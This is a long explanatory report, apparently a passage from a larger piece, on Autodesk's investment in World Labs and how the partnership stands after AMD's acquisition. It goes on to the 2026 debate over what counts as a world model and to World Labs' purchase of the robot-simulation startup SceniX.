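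Since AMD bought World Labs in November, it can't count any chips it supplies directly to World Labs as revenue, because a group's accounts leave out sales between its own companies.

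## Autodesk's $200 million investment

Autodesk's chief executive, Andrew Anagnost, announced the $200 million investment the same day World Labs announced the round. A company spokesperson told Construction Dive that it was Autodesk's largest investment in a startup.

Autodesk could easily afford the investment. Its *Q426 Opening Commentary*, the prepared remarks for its next results call, forecast free cash flow of $2.7 billion to $2.8 billion for its new financial year. The investment was about 7% of that, and a seventh of what Autodesk had spent on buying back its own shares the year before.

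### The terms

Besides receiving shares, Autodesk became an adviser to World Labs. Autodesk promised "close collaboration at the research and model level" to exchange ideas, shape direction and strengthen its own AI in the long term, but it didn't promise a product or set a date.

SiliconANGLE reported that the partnership would start with entertainment. It added, citing TechCrunch, that Autodesk might build World Labs' technology into its design tools. Neither point appears in Autodesk's announcement.

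Entertainment is a small part of Autodesk's business. According to the financial-data site OpenCapital, it brought in $86 million of Autodesk's revenue of about $1.9 billion in the quarter reported in November 2025. Entertainment revenue grew 3.6% from a year earlier, while the whole company's grew 18%. Autodesk is therefore unlikely to have spent $200 million for entertainment alone. But entertainment is a safer place to start than architecture, where a mistake in a model can end up on a construction site.

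The announcement also leaves open whether World Labs would receive any of Autodesk's data. That data would be valuable because engineering files describe the insides of objects as well as their surfaces. On the results call, Anagnost listed data first among the things needed to build AI for design, and said few companies had enough of it. Autodesk promises in its general AI principles to protect customers' personal data and intellectual property. None of these statements suggests that World Labs got customers' designs, but none explicitly rules it out.

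### What Autodesk sells and what it lacked

Autodesk dates from 1982, according to the investor-research company Quartr. Four of its best-known products do quite different jobs:

- AutoCAD is a general program for computer-aided design (CAD), which people use to make precise technical drawings and 3D models.
- Revit is for buildings. An architect assembles a model from objects such as walls, doors and pipes, and the software produces the drawings from it.
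- Fusion is for designing and manufacturing parts and machines.
- Maya is for animation and visual effects. Artists use it to build characters and scenes and make them move.

Maya is the closest to Marble because its users mostly care about how a scene looks. Users of the other three need designs precise enough for someone to build.

Autodesk also develops its own generative models, called "neural CAD", which it presented at its user conference in autumn 2025. These models generate geometry that a designer can edit in CAD software, rather than a picture. For example, if an engineer asks for a bracket, the result should have faces and holes that the engineer can resize. In May 2026 Anagnost said that Autodesk's 3D foundation models "directly reason about geometry and physical relationships", according to OpenCapital. *Autodesk's $200m bet on spatial AI*, an article in the architecture and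 engineering trade magazine AEC Magazine, was more critical and called the company's efforts so far narrowly scoped.

World Labs' Marble generates a whole setting from a sentence or a photograph, including the lighting and clutter. A model that can generate a single part, such as a bracket, can't necessarily generate the workshop around it. This ability to generate settings was the main thing World Labs had that Autodesk's design tools lacked.

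Anagnost gave a broader reason, writing that Autodesk's customers need AI that understands space, structure, materials, physics and time. Marble covers only space, and imperfectly. The investment makes more sense as a bet on World Labs' later research than on the product it was selling.

### A wall with a door

A splat scene records how a place looks, while a CAD or building model records exact surfaces, dimensions, parts and the rules that connect them. For example, a wall might be 4 metres long, 2.7 metres high and 20 centimetres thick, with a door 0.9 metres wide and 2.1 metres high in the middle. That leaves 1.55 metres of wall on each side of the door.

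| | Building model | Splat scene |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | one object with a length, height, thickness and layers of material | thousands of coloured ellipsoids close to a flat surface |
| Door | one object attached to the wall, with a size, position and opening direction | more ellipsoids, with no label to separate them from the wall |
| Light, shadows and scratches | usually absent until someone adds them for a picture | part of the colours |

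The rules in a building model are called constraints. Seen from the front, the door is a rectangle with four corners. Each corner has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, so the software needs eight numbers to draw the door. Eight constraints determine them:

- The top and bottom edges are horizontal (two constraints).
- The left and right edges are vertical (two).
- The bottom edge is on the floor.
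- The width is 0.9 metres.
- The height is 2.1 metres.
- The left edge is 1.55 metres from the left end of the wall.

The architect moves the door 20 centimetres to the right by changing 1.55 to 1.75. The software closes the gap on the left, cuts a new opening on the right and updates every drawing that shows the door. The area of the visible wall stays at 8.91 square metres. If the architect had set a rule to keep the door centred, the software would warn that the move breaks it.

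In the splat scene, someone first has to work out which splats belong to the door. If each covers about 2 by 2 centimetres, the door has roughly 4,700. Adding 20 centimetres to their horizontal positions moves the door but leaves a hole 20 centimetres wide and 2.1 metres high. Filling it takes about 1,050 new splats that match the wall. About the same number of old wall splats now overlap the door on the other side, and someone has to delete them.

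Even then, the picture may look wrong, because the shadow beside the old door frame is part of the wall's colours and stays where it was. WorldAct, the research system that takes Marble's scenes apart, automates some of this work. Exporting the scene as an ordinary mesh wouldn't help much, because it would replace the ellipsoids with triangles that also have no label for the door.

### What a converter would have to infer

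A program that turned the splat scene into a building model would first need the correct scale, and Marble's scale is only approximate. If it is 3% too large, the 90-centimetre door measures 92.7 centimetres. The program could correct this by assuming a standard door width, but manufacturers sell doors in several widths.

It would then have to fit flat surfaces to a cloud of soft ellipsoids and decide whether a one-centimetre bump is part of the design or an error. These problems are difficult but familiar, since engineers already make building models from laser scans.

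The inside of the wall is harder to model, because a view from one room doesn't show how thick the wall is, what it is made of or whether it holds up the floor above. Image analysis can't reliably recover these details. For an existing building, someone would have to consult the original drawings or inspect the wall. A wall that Marble has invented has no true thickness, so the program could use a default, such as 20 centimetres, and let the architect change it.

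The program would also have to guess the designer's intentions. Suppose the architect later lengthens the wall to 5 metres by moving its right end. The door's left edge should then be at one of these positions:

- 1.55 metres from the left end, if the architect wanted a fixed distance from that end
- 2.05 metres, if the door was supposed to stay centred
- 2.55 metres, if the architect wanted a fixed distance from the right end

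All three rules produce exactly the same picture of the original wall, so the picture can't show which one is right.

Fusion has an AI feature, AutoConstrain, that attempts an easier version of this task by suggesting constraints for a designer's sketch. By early 2026 it had supplied more than 3.8 million constraints, up from 2.6 million a quarter earlier. Autodesk said commercial users accepted almost two thirds of its suggestions and 90% of the resulting sketches were fully constrained, meaning nothing in them could still shift. Users rejected the other suggestions even though AutoConstrain starts from clean lines in a CAD file, while a converter for splat scenes would have to find the lines first.

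*Autodesk makes $200m investment in World Labs* (2026), an article in the trade publication Architosh, identified the same gap. It said that architects and engineers must turn image-based AI output into precise parametric data, meaning shapes controlled by numbers and rules. The article said that work on this conversion had begun, but that the conversion remained "a vital bridge piece" for using such tools in architecture and construction.

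### Using both without converting

The simplest way to combine the two companies' products is to show their outputs in one scene without converting either to the other's format. A furniture maker could design a desk in Fusion and generate an office in Marble. The maker would correct the office's scale using something of known size, such as a door, then export the desk as a mesh and place it on the office floor. Software that draws both formats can compare how far the desk and the office's contents are from the camera, so that a plant in front of the desk hides part of it.

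The desk's dimensions stay exact in the Fusion file, and only the surroundings are approximate. Lighting is the main difficulty, because the colours of the office's splats already include its light. Someone has to light the desk to match and add its shadow to the floor. DEVELOP3D's *Autodesk bets $200 million on World Labs’ AI* lists this kind of product visualisation among Marble's possible uses.

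An architect could also work in the other direction, exporting a building's rough shape and using it as a layout in Chisel, Marble's mode for building scenes from simple blocks. The architect could then quickly compare a brick version with a timber one. However, Marble restyles what it imports, so the architect should treat the result as an illustration and keep working on the original model.

Other companies were already building design tools on Marble through its public interface. Architosh describes Fenestra, a web application that turns an image or text prompt into a 3D environment and lets users combine it with 2D images. Another tool, Interior AI, advertised itself with the line "Fire your interior designer", which Architosh disliked. Autodesk, by contrast, says AI should expand what people can design "rather than replace them".

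These applications show that Autodesk could have used Marble without buying shares, by paying for worlds like any other developer. The investment gave it contact with World Labs' researchers and some influence over what they built next.

In construction, the two kinds of data could be used together. Lalith Subramanian, an Autodesk vice-president, told Construction Dive that AI able to reason in 3D would support prefabrication, inspection and progress tracking on building sites. If the building model puts the door 1.55 metres from the end of the wall and a scan of the site puts it at 1.75, the builders have made a 20-centimetre mistake. This comparison works only if the scene records the site accurately. Marble fills gaps with plausible inventions, so it could hide a mistake or show one that the builders didn't make.

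In Autodesk's results for the quarter to April 2026, Anagnost said the company could check unreliable AI output against real-world constraints with its existing parametric and physics software (Autodesk, 2026). For example, a generative model could propose a room, and Autodesk's software could reject a door too narrow for a wheelchair. But the software needs to know which part of the room is the door, so for a splat scene the conversion problem has to be solved first.

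### How the trade press received the deal

Architosh called the investment "a strong strategic play" and thought Marble suited most of Autodesk's fields. It asked how World Labs' technology might interact with neural CAD, which it thought had a different purpose, and expected that designers could combine the two.

AEC Magazine found the research credible but described the deal as a long-term bet. It warned readers not to expect AI with spatial awareness in their everyday tools soon, because Marble was still a considerable distance from helping a structural engineer. It also noted that Autodesk would be only one voice among several large, technically sophisticated investors. Nvidia, one of those investors, helps pay for the magazine's AI coverage. The magazine says it keeps its editorial independence, and its caution here supports that. (Its article also puts World Labs' valuation in 2024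 at about $4 billion, far above the figure in reports from that year.)

The announcement came at an awkward time for a company that promised AI would not replace people. On 22 January, less than four weeks earlier, Autodesk had said it would cut about 1,000 jobs, or 7% of its staff. Most of the cuts were in customer-facing sales teams, and Autodesk described them as the last phase of a sales reorganisation. They are therefore poor evidence that Autodesk was replacing designers with AI or cutting jobs to pay for its investment in World Labs.

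### Results by December 2026

By early December 2026, neither company had publicly released a joint product, a file converter or a research paper. The collaboration hadn't necessarily failed, because Autodesk had promised only an exchange of ideas and research, which can affect a model in ways outsiders can't see.

World Labs says developers can bring the abilities of Atlas, its newest model, into existing tools "including Blender", a free 3D program that competes with Autodesk's Maya. Autodesk's stake evidently didn't keep the technology out of rival software, though a developer could write a similar connection for Maya.

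Autodesk's most concrete AI results came from its own products. According to CFi.CN's *欧特克AI提效90% 上调2027指引* (2026), a summary of Autodesk's November results, an AI workflow in testing cut the time to produce Revit drawings by more than 90%. Including human review, the saving was still more than 50%. The software works on Revit's own building models, so it doesn't have to reconstruct a wall from its appearance.

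### The partnership under AMD

AMD's purchase of World Labs in November makes the partnership's future uncertain. Neither Autodesk nor AMD has said publicly whether Autodesk remains an adviser. AMD paid in its own stock, so Autodesk should now hold a very small stake in a large chipmaker instead of a significant one in a startup, which gives it much less influence as a shareholder. Any continuing right to advise or work with the researchers would depend on a contract that neither company has published.

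According to Evertiq, Li became AMD's chief scientist and an executive vice-president, reporting to chief executive Lisa Su. Li had strongly supported the work with Autodesk, so her senior position may help it continue. AMD also has a reason to stay on good terms with Autodesk because it sells processors for workstations that run Autodesk's software. But Li now has responsibilities across a much larger company, and AMD decides what World Labs' researchers work on.

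Anagnost presented the investment as "a different path" from the money going into ever-larger models and data centres. Seven months later, World Labs agreed to be acquired by AMD, which sells chips for those data centres.

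## What counts as a world model: the dispute in 2026

Autodesk invested in the hope of AI that understands materials, physics and time as well as space. World Labs, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and AMI Labs all say they are working towards something like this and call it a world model, but their systems do very different things. When AMI Labs raised its money in March 2026, its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, joked that in six months "every company will call itself a world model to raise funding", according to Noqta's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI Labs With $1.03 Billion Seed Round*. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports a similar complaint from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thinks the term has come to stand for everything that existing AI systems lack.

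### Renderers, simulators and planners

On 3 June 2026 World Labs proposed classifying world models by what they produce. The classification starts from the reinforcement-learning loop of actions, states and observations.

- A renderer outputs observations, usually pixels for people to look at. It succeeds if the picture looks right.
- A simulator outputs state, in a form that people and computer programs can measure and use. An architect might take dimensions from it, and a robot might practise in it.
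- A planner outputs actions. Given an observation and a goal, it chooses what the agent should do next.

Reinforcement learning textbooks call the loop a partially observable Markov decision process and describe it with three functions:

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim O(o_t \mid s_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_1, \ldots, o_t, \text{goal})$$

Here s is the state, a the action and o the observation at time t. T gives the probability of each possible next state, O gives the probability of each observation, and π chooses the action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) matches World Labs' categories to this scheme. A simulator approximates T, a renderer approximates O, and a planner compares possible futures before choosing an action. One system can do all three jobs, and World Labs expects a single model to do so eventually.

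World Labs requires a simulator to output a state, while *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* requires it to represent how the state changes when someone intervenes. A motionless 3D scene can meet World Labs' requirement but not the paper's.

The idea of a world model dates back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that people carry in their heads a small-scale model of reality and of their own possible actions, which lets them try out alternatives and prepare for events. Neural network researchers took up the idea in the late 1980s and early 1990s. According to Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularised the term "world model" and was the first to train such a model on visual input.

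In reinforcement learning, "world model" still has a fairly exact meaning. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines it as a learned version of the transition function T, which gives the next state after an action, combined with a predictor of rewards. Together they let an agent plan by simulating the results of its actions. The survey found no definition that everyone accepts.

### Genie: the next frame

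Google DeepMind's Genie generates interactive video one frame at a time. *Game Worlds on Tap* describes how, in December 2024, Genie 2 predicted each frame from the previous frames and the user's keyboard input. Genie 2 therefore did the work of both a graphics engine and a physics engine. World Labs' demonstrations that month produced a 3D scene and left the physics to other software.

Google first let the public use Genie in January 2026, when it opened Genie 3 to some American subscribers. Starling Lab (2026), which works on the authenticity of digital records, tried it with a 1930s photograph of migrant workers. The resulting scene looked like more documentation of the same place, although the model had made it up.

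Google announced Genie 4, the current version of Genie, on 27 October, with sound and more natural human movement (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026, *Genie 4*). Subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan got access on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Users can change a running scene by typing, for example to start a storm. According to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026), a separate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, monitors the frames, plans the steps of the event and checks whether they have happened.

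The best evidence for Genie is its demonstrations, in which objects collide, water flows and a ball rolls when the user bumps into it. Google doesn't use a game engine to generate these scenes, so the network must have learned the effects from data. But according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, the model supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, and objects and details can drift. In Google's own footage, viewers noticed a castle tower change from square to round within about 11 seconds. A motorcyclist also acquired a helmet, although the prompt had specified none. Popular AI, which collected these observations, notes that Google hasn't published a physics benchmark that others could repeat.

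### Cosmos: video for robots and vehicles

Nvidia's Cosmos 3 falls into all three of World Labs' categories. Nvidia describes it as a single open model that interprets images, generates video and predicts actions. An autoregressive part interprets the scene, and a diffusion part generates the output.

On 5 November Nvidia (2026) released new versions for interactive simulation. According to O’Shei (2026), in *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*, there are four, each with 16 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Two of them take opposite approaches to physics:

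- Sim-Transfer leaves the physics to a conventional simulator, which calculates depth, contacts and the outlines of objects. The neural network turns these into realistic camera images.
- Sim-Bimanual does without the simulator. It receives 59 values for a two-armed robot's joints and predicts what the cameras will see next.

Video predicted from actions tends to degrade because each small error becomes part of the input for the next frame. For example, the image of a firm grip can dissolve into noise. Nvidia trains its model on the model's own generated video so that it learns to continue from imperfect frames. Nvidia also made the model faster by cutting the number of noise-removal steps to four.

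Cosmos has more measured results than Genie. Nvidia says Cosmos ranks first among open models on more than eight leaderboards for image generation, visual reasoning and action prediction. O'Shei thinks the real test will be whether robots and cars trained on the new models' output work properly on physical hardware.

### Joint-embedding models: prediction without pixels

Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks that generating images of the future is the wrong task for a world model. The title of Leiphone's report on his September talk at a computer vision conference, *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, calls pixel prediction a false problem. A video model has to render every leaf on a tree correctly, which is detail that a robot walking past the tree doesn't need.

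LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Litman (2026), in *The Annotated JEPA*, explains the principle. A network called the encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, its representation. A second network, the predictor, then predicts the representation of something it hasn't seen. In a model for robots, that is the next camera picture, and training reduces this error:

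$$L = \lVert\, g(f(x_t), a_t) - f(x_{t+1}) \,\rVert^2$$

Here f is the encoder, g is the predictor, x_t is the current picture and a_t is the action. The formula doesn't require the model to draw the next picture, x_{t+1}, so the encoder can omit the leaves.

The formula also has an unwanted solution, in which the encoder gives every picture the same list of numbers. The prediction error is then always zero, but the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and preventing it has taken much engineering. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* called these systems "notoriously fragile" when LeCun's team published LeWorldModel, a new attempt to make them stable.

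*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) presented a newer model of this type in October. The model prevents collapse by requiring its representations to follow a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. It also learns to propose actions, so it can act directly or test several possible actions first. On tasks involving a lot of contact with objects, it succeeded 89.7% of the time, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs. On longer tasks, the success rate rose from 10.9% to 46.2%, and planning was 32 times faster.

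These are large improvements, but they are measured against older models of the same family, and LeWAM still failed more than half of the longer tasks. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) had reported in June that new papers from LeCun's circle supported the theory but found the existing models brittle.

### A cup near the edge of a table

Suppose a cup stands 15 centimetres from the edge of a table, and a robot arm knocks it towards the edge at one metre per second. If the table were long enough, the cup would slide this far before friction stopped it:

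$$d = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

Here v is the starting speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and μ measures the friction between the cup and the table, which can differ between tables that look exactly the same. If μ is 0.4, the cup stops after about 13 centimetres and stays on the table. If μ is 0.3, it needs 17 centimetres to stop, so it goes over the edge. From a table 75 centimetres high, it then falls for about 0.4 seconds and lands roughly 13 centimetres out.

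| System | What it stores | What it predicts | What a robot could read from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble | splats and a coarse collision mesh, with no separate cup | nothing about the push | the table's height and the distance to its edge, roughly to scale |
| Genie 4 | earlier frames and numbers inside the network | the next frames and sounds | pictures of a plausible result |
| Cosmos 3, Sim-Transfer | the cup's position and properties, in a separate simulator | what cameras would record | exact positions and contacts, plus realistic pictures |
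| Cosmos 3, Sim-Bimanual | earlier frames and the robot's joint values | the next camera frames | pictures that follow from its own movements |
| LeWAM | a list of numbers for the current view | the list that would follow each action | which action to take |

With Marble, a developer would have to cut the cup out of the scene, give it a weight and a friction coefficient, and load everything into a physics simulator, which would then make the prediction. That prediction could be precise to the millimetre and still be wrong, because the developer had to guess whether the friction coefficient was 0.3 or 0.4. Sim-Transfer has the same weakness.

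Genie would show the cup sliding and perhaps falling. It has learned from data how such scenes usually go, which may include roughly how slippery a polished table is. But the user can't look up or correct the implicit friction value. A robot would also need separate vision software to work out from the pictures where the cup had landed.

LeWAM's output is even less readable. Suppose its representation had only two numbers, and the robot's goal was to move the cup closer to the edge without dropping it. A picture of the goal gives (0.5, 0.9). The model predicts (0.4, 0.9) for a gentle push and (0.9, 0.1) for a hard one. The gentle push ends up 0.1 from the goal and the hard push about 0.89, so the robot pushes gently. The robot can make a sensible choice without calculating a distance in centimetres, but another program couldn't use those numbers to find the cup, because neither stands for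 its position.

### Does consistency require explicit 3D?

World Labs argues that a renderer's world shows inconsistencies on closer inspection because the model has no explicit representation of 3D structure. Genie's changing tower is the kind of error one would expect from such a model.

A model that generates video frame by frame must make very few errors to keep an object unchanged. At 24 frames per second, a minute of video has 1,440 frames. If each new frame has a one-in-1,000 chance of altering the cup, and the model never repairs a mistake, the original cup has about a 24% chance (0.999^1440) of surviving the minute. At one in 10,000, the chance is about 87%. These error rates are invented for illustration. Software that stores the scene, such as a game engine, doesn't have this problem.

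The arithmetic also suggests that a frame-by-frame model could become consistent enough for many uses if its error rate kept falling. A September article on 虎嗅网 describes two camps on this question. One expects 3D structure to emerge once a model predicts video well enough. The other, which includes World Labs, builds camera positions and geometry into the model from the start. Popular AI rightly notes that Genie's mistakes don't prove it has no internal map of the scene, because outsiders know too little about how it works.

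However, a learned map can be good enough for ordinary situations and still fail in unusual ones. 蒋 describes a 2024 study of a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to take a detour. An attractive one-minute video is similarly limited as evidence, because it shows only the route the demonstrator chose.

Explicit 3D is therefore not strictly necessary, but it is still the surest way to keep an untouched cup in place for an hour, and it can come from a different model than the pictures do. O'Shei considers Sim-Transfer's division of labour far more reliable for checking robot policies than hoping that a network has learned inertia. That is one developer's judgement, and Nvidia released both kinds of model.

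### Does a static scene count?

Li defined the term in *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, published in August 2026 by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, which she co-founded. She described a world model as a system that builds an internal representation of an environment and uses it to predict what happens after an action, such as moving an object or opening a door. Marble can't predict the result of either action, so it is not a complete world model by her definition.

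*From language models to world models*, an article by the French data protection authority CNIL, contrasts modelling the real world with LeCun's more ambitious aim of also envisaging its possible futures. Genie's developers also stress change, telling heise online in *Like 2021 with LLMs* that their model learns how a world responds to actions. *World Models* proposes two terms to settle the dispute. "Predictive world models" forecast the results of actions and help with decisions, while "generative world simulators" produce realistic sensory data. Marble is closer to the second group, and LeWAM belongs in the first.

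World Labs could reply that moving a camera is an action too. When a visitor only walks around and looks, the visitor's position is the only part of the state that changes. Marble's scene and an ordinary graphics program can then predict every view correctly throughout the visit, which is all an architect needs to show a client around a building.

Marble is a world model in the broad sense because it represents and generates an environment. In the older sense, it supplies only one component of a world model, the starting state. A physics simulator has to supply the rest, so anyone who buys Marble to train robots will need one too.

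### Is World Labs' classification neutral?

World Labs had some reason to present its categories as neutral. They come from a standard textbook diagram, and the company put its own RTFM beside Genie 3 among the renderers. A Stanford HAI policy brief also uses them to argue that governments should test planners more strictly than renderers, because a planner's mistakes can injure people. Li co-wrote the brief, so it isn't independent support.

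World Labs is less neutral in how it ranks the categories. It calls the simulator the most consequential of the three and names Marble as its first move into simulation. Three months later it described its next model, Atlas, as a "world simulator".

The definition also contains two standards. World Labs first says that a simulator's output must be "geometrically, physically or dynamically faithful", so good geometry alone is enough and Marble can qualify. A sentence later, World Labs requires physics that obeys Newton's laws and objects that move as they should, which Marble does not provide. Other generative models would also struggle to meet this second standard, since *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey that compares world models with traditional simulators, found that they still fall well short of a rigorous simulator.

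Under the easier standard, a motionless scene oddly counts as a simulator, while Genie, in which a ball rolls away when the user bumps into it, counts only as a renderer. This is because the classification sorts systems by the format of their output, which does not show that Genie, unlike Marble, predicts change.

Joint-embedding models don't fit well either, because their main output is neither a picture nor a measurement. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* accommodates them by allowing a simulator's state to be latent, meaning it consists of learned numbers without labels.

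*Reduced-Order Models* (2026), which deals with models of specific physical systems where mistakes have serious consequences, criticises the categories from an engineer's point of view. It objects that World Labs' classification doesn't consider whether a model can detect when it is wrong. For a robot about to push the cup, a warning that the friction is uncertain would be more useful than a beautiful picture of the fall.

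The three terms are still useful for describing what a product delivers. World Labs' claim that simulation matters most is a business argument, and the company hasn't limited itself to simulation. Its *Research & Insights* page lists Frameboy, a real-time version of Atlas for exploring worlds interactively, introduced on 5 November.

### No common test

No public benchmark appears to score all four approaches on the same task, and the existing measures suit particular kinds of output. The Fréchet video distance, a common score for video, measures how closely a set of generated clips resembles real ones. *World Models* points out that a video generator can do well on it and be called a world model without predicting the effect of any action. A small model that plans effectively may seem too limited to count as a world model.

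LeWAM's 89.7% therefore can't be compared with Nvidia's leaderboard positions, and neither Genie nor Marble has a similar figure. Li told Stanford HAI that most current benchmarks measure visual quality, and that leading models now get nearly perfect scores on simulated tasks but remain unreliable in the real world. The policy brief concludes that no existing benchmark is good enough to justify approving a world model for safety-critical uses.

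The article on 虎嗅网 goes further and argues that a single benchmark table makes little sense because the companies are solving different problems. Picture quality would indeed be a pointless test for LeWAM, but the developers of all four approaches hope to help robots, so a benchmark could measure how well a robot does with each. Researchers could use each system, with whatever extra software it needs, to predict whether the cup will fall from each of a hundred tables, then push a real cup on each table and count the correct predictions. Popular AI suggests similar tests for Genie, such as hiding an object behind a wall, walking away and returning to check that it is still there.

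The test needs a real cup. Amy Zegart, another author of the Stanford brief, gives the example of a self-driving car trained and tested in the same simulated city. If the simulation underestimates how slippery wet roads are, the car learns to drive too fast in the rain and still passes its test. Similarly, a robot trained in a simulator that sets the table's friction at 0.4 would learn that the push is safe, and a second trial in that simulator would give the same result. The mistake would show up only when the robot knocked a cup off a real table with a friction of 0.3.

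## Robotics after the round: SceniX and training robots in simulated scenes

World Labs had named robotics as one use of its $1 billion. Five months after the round, it bought SceniX, a startup that builds simulations for training and testing robots. Both companies were trying to make up for a shortage of robot data.

### Why robot data is scarce

As Fei-Fei Li noted in the Cisco talk, physical data is much scarcer than text. Robot developers need records of what a robot sensed, how it moved and what happened next, which everyday life doesn't produce. Robohub's *Interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* (2026) describes the standard method. Developers collect hundreds of expert demonstrations on a real robot, train a policy to imitate them and then run the policy many times on the same robot. The work on the real robot is slow and hard to repeat exactly, because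 parts fail and the lighting and the objects' positions shift. Each new task also takes more lab time.

Demonstrations also limit how fast the trained robot works. Yunzhu Li, one of SceniX's founders, discussed this with Fei-Fei Li and the investor Martin Casado in July 2026. According to the transcript in StationLM's *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (2026), Yunzhu Li said that people operating a robot remotely are usually slower than people doing the task by hand, while many of SceniX's clients want robots that are faster than people. Replaying the movements at double speed doesn't solve this, because gravity stays the same and a cable hanging from the gripper starts to swing when the gripper moves faster.

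Testing takes even more patience. Yunzhu Li's yardstick is how long it takes to tell a policy that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 92% of the time. If each policy gets n trials, the typical random error in the measured difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. With 100 trials each, the error is about 4 percentage points, twice the difference the developer is looking for. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), each policy needs about 3,200 trials. At one minute per trial, including the time to put the objects back, the comparison would occupy one robot for about 107 hours. A simulator can run many trials at once and put the objects back instantly.

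### Marble scenes in robot simulators

Marble was first used in robotics to generate settings for simulated robots. On the day Marble opened to the public, World Labs published experiments by two robotics researchers, Abhishek Joshi and Hang Yin, in *Scaling Robotic Simulation with Marble* (2025). Joshi generated a kitchen and loaded its collision mesh into MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The robot, pan, boxes, microwave and bin came from other software. Joshi then controlled the simulated robot through a long task and used Marble's splats to render the final images. Yin sent a four-legged robot through a Marble house and had an industrial arm stack bins in a Marble warehouse, again adding the robots, boxes and conveyor belt separately.

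Joshi said that one good simulated environment can take weeks to build by hand, and that Marble produced several in hours. World Labs also reported better transfer to real robots, but all the demonstrations took place in simulators. The researchers still planned to add working doors and drawers.

A tutorial by Nvidia, *Simulate Robotic Environments Faster with NVIDIA Isaac Sim and World Labs Marble*, shows how much physical information a scene of this kind lacks. The user places a one-metre cube in a Marble kitchen to check its scale and finds that the kitchen has to be twice as large. (Marble's exports are now closer to real size.) When the simulation starts, the cube lands on a floor the user has added but passes through the splats. It can collide with the kitchen only after the user imports the collider mesh and aligns it with the splats. The tutorial ends with a wheeled robot driving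 around the room, a task for which the shapes of the floor and furniture are enough.

Lightwheel, a company that tests robot models in simulation, used Marble to create varied scenes. World Labs' *Generating the World Layer* (2025) describes the process, which can start with a single 360-degree photograph of a real room. Marble turns the photograph into a scene, and Lightwheel adds objects with realistic physical properties. The result is a "digital cousin", a room that resembles the original without copying it exactly. Marble's tendency to depart from its input does little harm here, because a robot meant for thousands of homes should practise in many different rooms anyway. A robot that will work at one particular bench needs a "digital twin", which matches the real bench in details such as the width of a box and the way a cable bends. SceniX specialised in digital twins.

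### The purchase of SceniX

World Labs announced the purchase on 21 July 2026. 钛媒体's *World Labs收购SceniX后，李飞飞与李昀烛揭秘具身智能终局* gives 22 July, probably because of the time difference with China. World Labs did not disclose the price or other terms, so it is unclear how much of the $1 billion, if any, went into the deal.

SceniX had three technical founders. Yunzhu Li, an assistant professor at Columbia University, had spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher with Fei-Fei Li at Stanford. Changxi Zheng, also a Columbia professor, specialises in computer graphics and physical simulation and had worked at Tencent and the visual-effects company Weta. Sonny Hu, an engineer, had worked on computer vision at Amazon.

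They had built a simulation platform that focuses on the moment when a gripper touches something. According to 凤凰网's *李飞飞，收购了一家机器人仿真公司* (2026), it models surface texture, friction and how far a material gives way. It also simulates the robot's sense of its own position and the forces on it, and can randomly vary the lighting, surfaces and placement of objects.

The two companies met through Marble, which SceniX signed up for as an ordinary customer in late 2025. Fei-Fei Li said she only later realised that SceniX was her former colleague's company. Yunzhu Li said SceniX's method of capturing a scene was still "a little bit on the heavier side", because it needed dense measurements. World Labs had models that could work from a few pictures, but no comparable group of robotics researchers. Robotics companies had already been asking World Labs for help that it couldn't provide.

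The founders want to sell simulated worlds and related software to companies that have their own robots, rather than build robots themselves. They plan to start with places such as warehouses, where the customer controls part of the surroundings. Some clients want a simulation only for testing, while others also want a trained policy. Fei-Fei Li said World Labs wouldn't rush to merge the teams or their code. Her goal for the next two years was to have proven customers in a small number of industries. In November, all the tools on World Labs' home page were still for making and editing scenes.

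### From a real task to a simulation and back

SceniX calls its method real-to-sim-to-real. Developers copy a real scene into a simulator, train or test a policy there and then run it in the real scene. World Labs keeps many details of its current system private, but an earlier paper, *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (Zhang, Sha and colleagues, 2025), explains a version of the real-to-sim half. The researchers built simulations of three tasks: packing a plush sloth into a small box, threading a rope through a clip and pushing a T-shaped block to a target. Yunzhu Li and Zheng were on the team, and part of the work took place at SceniX.

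#### Capturing the scene

The researchers scanned the robot and its table with an iPhone, then scanned each object separately. Any surface the phone misses, such as the inside of the box, can become a hole or a blur in the simulation. The robot's wrist camera may then show the policy something it has never seen, and the gripper may hesitate or miss. World Labs also records the robot's sensors and demonstrations of the task, and it says its later model, Atlas, can help build such simulations from video.

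#### Rebuilding its look and geometry

An app turned the scans into Gaussian splats, and the researchers separated these into robot, objects and background. Software then lined up the scanned robot with its engineering model and assigned each of the robot's splats to a part of the arm, so the splats move with the arm. If the alignment is a centimetre off, the simulated gripper always closes a centimetre to one side of where it should.

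Colour needs correcting too, because the phone and the robot's cameras record it differently. The researchers compared five pairs of real and simulated pictures and fitted a formula for each colour channel:

$$f(p) = f_0 + f_1\,p + f_2\,p^2$$

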